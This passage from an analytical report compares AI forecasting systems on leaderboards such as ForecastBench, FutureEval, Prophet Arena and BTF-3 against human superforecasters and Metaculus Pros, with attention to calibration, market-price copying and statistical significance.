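Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones, so higher values are better. The constant depends only on the questions and is about 0.20 here. Gemini had a calibration error of 0.012 and a refinement of 0.069, compared with 0.005 and 0.075 for Claude. Roughly half of Claude's advantage therefore came from better calibration, which a developer could partly match with a correction such as Platt scaling.

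If Gemini's errors came mostly from overconfidence, it would rank higher in Echo at a small σ, where wins count most, than in a table of average Brier scores.

Question mix and time horizon can also change how models rank. Almost a third of Metaculus's tournament questions have numeric answers, and Prophet Arena has a large sports section. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding an entry to its main ranking, while Echo reports a stable rank after 5.4 days. A model that responds well to the current week's news could therefore do better on Echo than on ForecastBench, even if both tests are sound.

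### Lightning Rod's Foresight models

Lightning Rod is the company most similar to UniPat. It is also small and has a specialised forecaster, but it trains its models on the outcomes of past events, the method described in *Future-as-Label*. Lightning Rod announced in *How We Built the Number 1 AI Forecaster* that its Foresight V3 had reached first place on Prophet Arena, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

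Lightning Rod announced the result, but the Chicago researchers choose the leaderboard's events and score the forecasts. Every model works from the same context, so Foresight V3 can't owe its lead to a better search tool or to an agent system that gathers more evidence. Echo's published results lack this control. Like UniPat's announcement, Lightning Rod's gives no margin or confidence interval for the lead.

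Foresight V3 also entered ForecastBench, where it ranked fourth in early July 2026 with an index of 67.7, according to Lightning Rod. The superforecasters ranked first with 69.3, a difference of about 0.010 in Brier score. Ranking first on one independent test and fourth on another is good evidence that the model is among the strongest, but not that it is the best.

For its successor, Foresight V4, Lightning Rod published a test of its own, in which the new model came first:

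| Model | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight V4, full reasoning | 0.163 | 6.5 points |
| Foresight V3 | 0.171 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.178 | 9.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.190 | 14.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.193 | 13.5 points |

Much of Foresight's advantage over the general models seems to come from calibration. Shifting Gemini's forecasts with hindsight to close its calibration gap of 14.2 percentage points would lower its score by at least 0.020 (0.142²). Foresight V4's whole lead over Gemini is 0.027. The source of the advantage may not matter to a customer who needs accurate probabilities, but an advantage from calibration is weaker evidence for the company's explanation that its training teaches the model about cause and effect.

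Lightning Rod doesn't give the number of questions in this test, but it does report average Brier scores, calibration and a comparison with a simple base-rate guess, which UniPat has not published for EchoZ-1.0. Foresight V4 is also open to the public, so sceptics can test it on new questions.

### Have bots caught up with professional forecasters?

As of May 2026, Metaculus's Pro forecasters had beaten bots in every season in which it had compared them. In a snapshot of its leaderboard, the Pros had a skill score of 36.0, the combined forecast of ordinary Metaculus users had 22.4, and the best language model had 19.5. However, Metaculus runs those models with a single prompt, and its latest team comparison between Pros and the best custom bots was from the second quarter of 2025.

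Two months later, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued that the best bots had become roughly as good as the best people. The article extended the trend for language models to July 2026, added nine months of progress for a good agent system, and got a skill score of about 31. At the usual rate of 0.9 points a month, the remaining five points would take about six months. The article said the estimate for agent systems was probably out of date and too low, because several top human forecasters were no longer confident they could beat the bots.

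It also pointed to the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to both people and bots. Humans took the first two places in spring, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. The article concluded that humans and bots were too close to rank, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans elsewhere.

The finance part soon looked less certain. Preseen's bot had beaten every human in one of Metaculus's finance tournaments, but a human, MarcosO, was in first place in the third-quarter tournament. The article's stories of trading success are even weaker evidence, because people whose bots made a lot of money are much more likely to talk about it than people whose bots lost money. One founder, for example, said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

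### The argument over ForecastBench

That month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had earlier extrapolated that this would happen in November 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and where processing a lot of data gives a machine less of an advantage.

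"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi, the test gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour 41% of the time. The comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024 and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

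Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised a different objection. ForecastBench gives models the current market price on market questions, so a model can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection, but an independent recalculation supports it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the market price and found that 442 did worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

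Equal performance on these questions may therefore mean only that both are close to the market price. If the models on Echo have access to Polymarket's prices, small rating gaps, such as the one between EchoZ-1.0 and Gemini, may also partly reflect how closely each model's forecasts follow those prices.

### The latest comparisons with Pros

FutureEval avoids both problems, because the Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A team of ten bots, chosen by their results on other questions, competes with the team of ten Pros. The head-to-head score works like Metaculus's peer score but compares only the two teams, and a negative score means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0. For example, if the Pros gave 70% to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%.

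The spring 2026 results were very different. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, September 2026) put the bots' average at −1.25 (95% confidence interval: −4.87 to 2.37). That average is equivalent to the bots giving about 69% where the Pros gave 70%.

The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the Pros and the bots had nearly equal average scores because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This example shows that a win rate is a poor measure of accuracy. EchoZ-1.0's win rate against Polymarket in politics was almost the same as the Pros', at 63.2%.

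*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that the bots' average for the summer season was −0.26. The p-value of 0.935 implies a confidence interval from about −6.6 to 6.1, so either the bots or the Pros could still have a meaningful lead. Results this close can depend on a single question. In an older example from Metaculus, the Pros gave a 6% chance that Chinese youth unemployment would stay above 18%, while the bots gave 62%. It stayed above 18%. One such question among 99 would raise the bots' average by 2.4 points, which is more than the gap in spring.

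Four individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer season, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. In the spring tournament, Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while a bot had 90 minutes. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whose forecasts are better, but not of who would do better under the same conditions.

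Bots did even better in the summer Metaculus Cup, where a bot called laertes finished first. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that no AI had won the Cup before. The Cup had about fifty questions and many entrants, so winning it takes luck as well as skill. But laertes also led the summer bot tournament, which had 284 entrants, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

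By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered it settled that specialised systems equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. The FutureEval results are better evidence that bots equal the best people than that they beat them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. Two nearly level seasons fit that prediction, but they also fit a steady improvement in bots that has only just reached the human level.

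### The leading models in December 2026

BTF-3, FutureSearch's newer test, is the most detailed recent comparison of language models. It now has 2,386 questions, and its agents made their forecasts between June and August. The table shows some of the scores, which combine yes-or-no and numerical questions. Lower scores are better.

| Entry | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own system | 0.116 | 0.109–0.123 |
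| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 0.120 | 0.113–0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high effort | 0.132 | 0.125–0.139 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0.135 | 0.129–0.141 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 0.137 | 0.131–0.144 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 | 0.143–0.155 |

The effort settings make it hard to compare Claude with GPT. In Metaculus's spring tournament, eight pairs of bots differed only in this setting, and the version with more reasoning did better in every pair. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning and 4.6 without it. So at a higher setting, GPT-6 Astra might move closer to Claude Opus 5 or overtake it.

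Claude Opus 5 also had the most recent training data, which ran to May 2026, when some of the questions were written. FutureSearch looked for leaked answers and found none. The model gave wrong answers to all five questions it was asked about events in May, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. More recent knowledge could still have helped it search.

FutureSearch, like UniPat, came first on its own test, with a system that combines several agents' forecasts. But it has released the questions and published confidence intervals, both for entries' scores and for the differences between them. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 is only 0.005 but statistically significant. It also ranked high on outside tests, though not first. It came second among the 284 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament and 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench, where its index was 67.6 and the leader's was 69.5. If EchoZ-1.0 followed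 the same pattern, it would do well on outside tests without necessarily coming first.

None of these tests seems to have published results for Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 by early December. UniPat does not seem to have updated its own leaderboard since the spring either, so its March ranking covers an earlier generation of models. At Metaculus's estimate of 0.9 points a month, the best language models would have gained about eight points in the nine months since then, more than the six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the FutureEval leaderboard. EchoZ-1.0 was practically level with Gemini 3.1 Pro in March, so without an update it would probably be well behind the leaders now.
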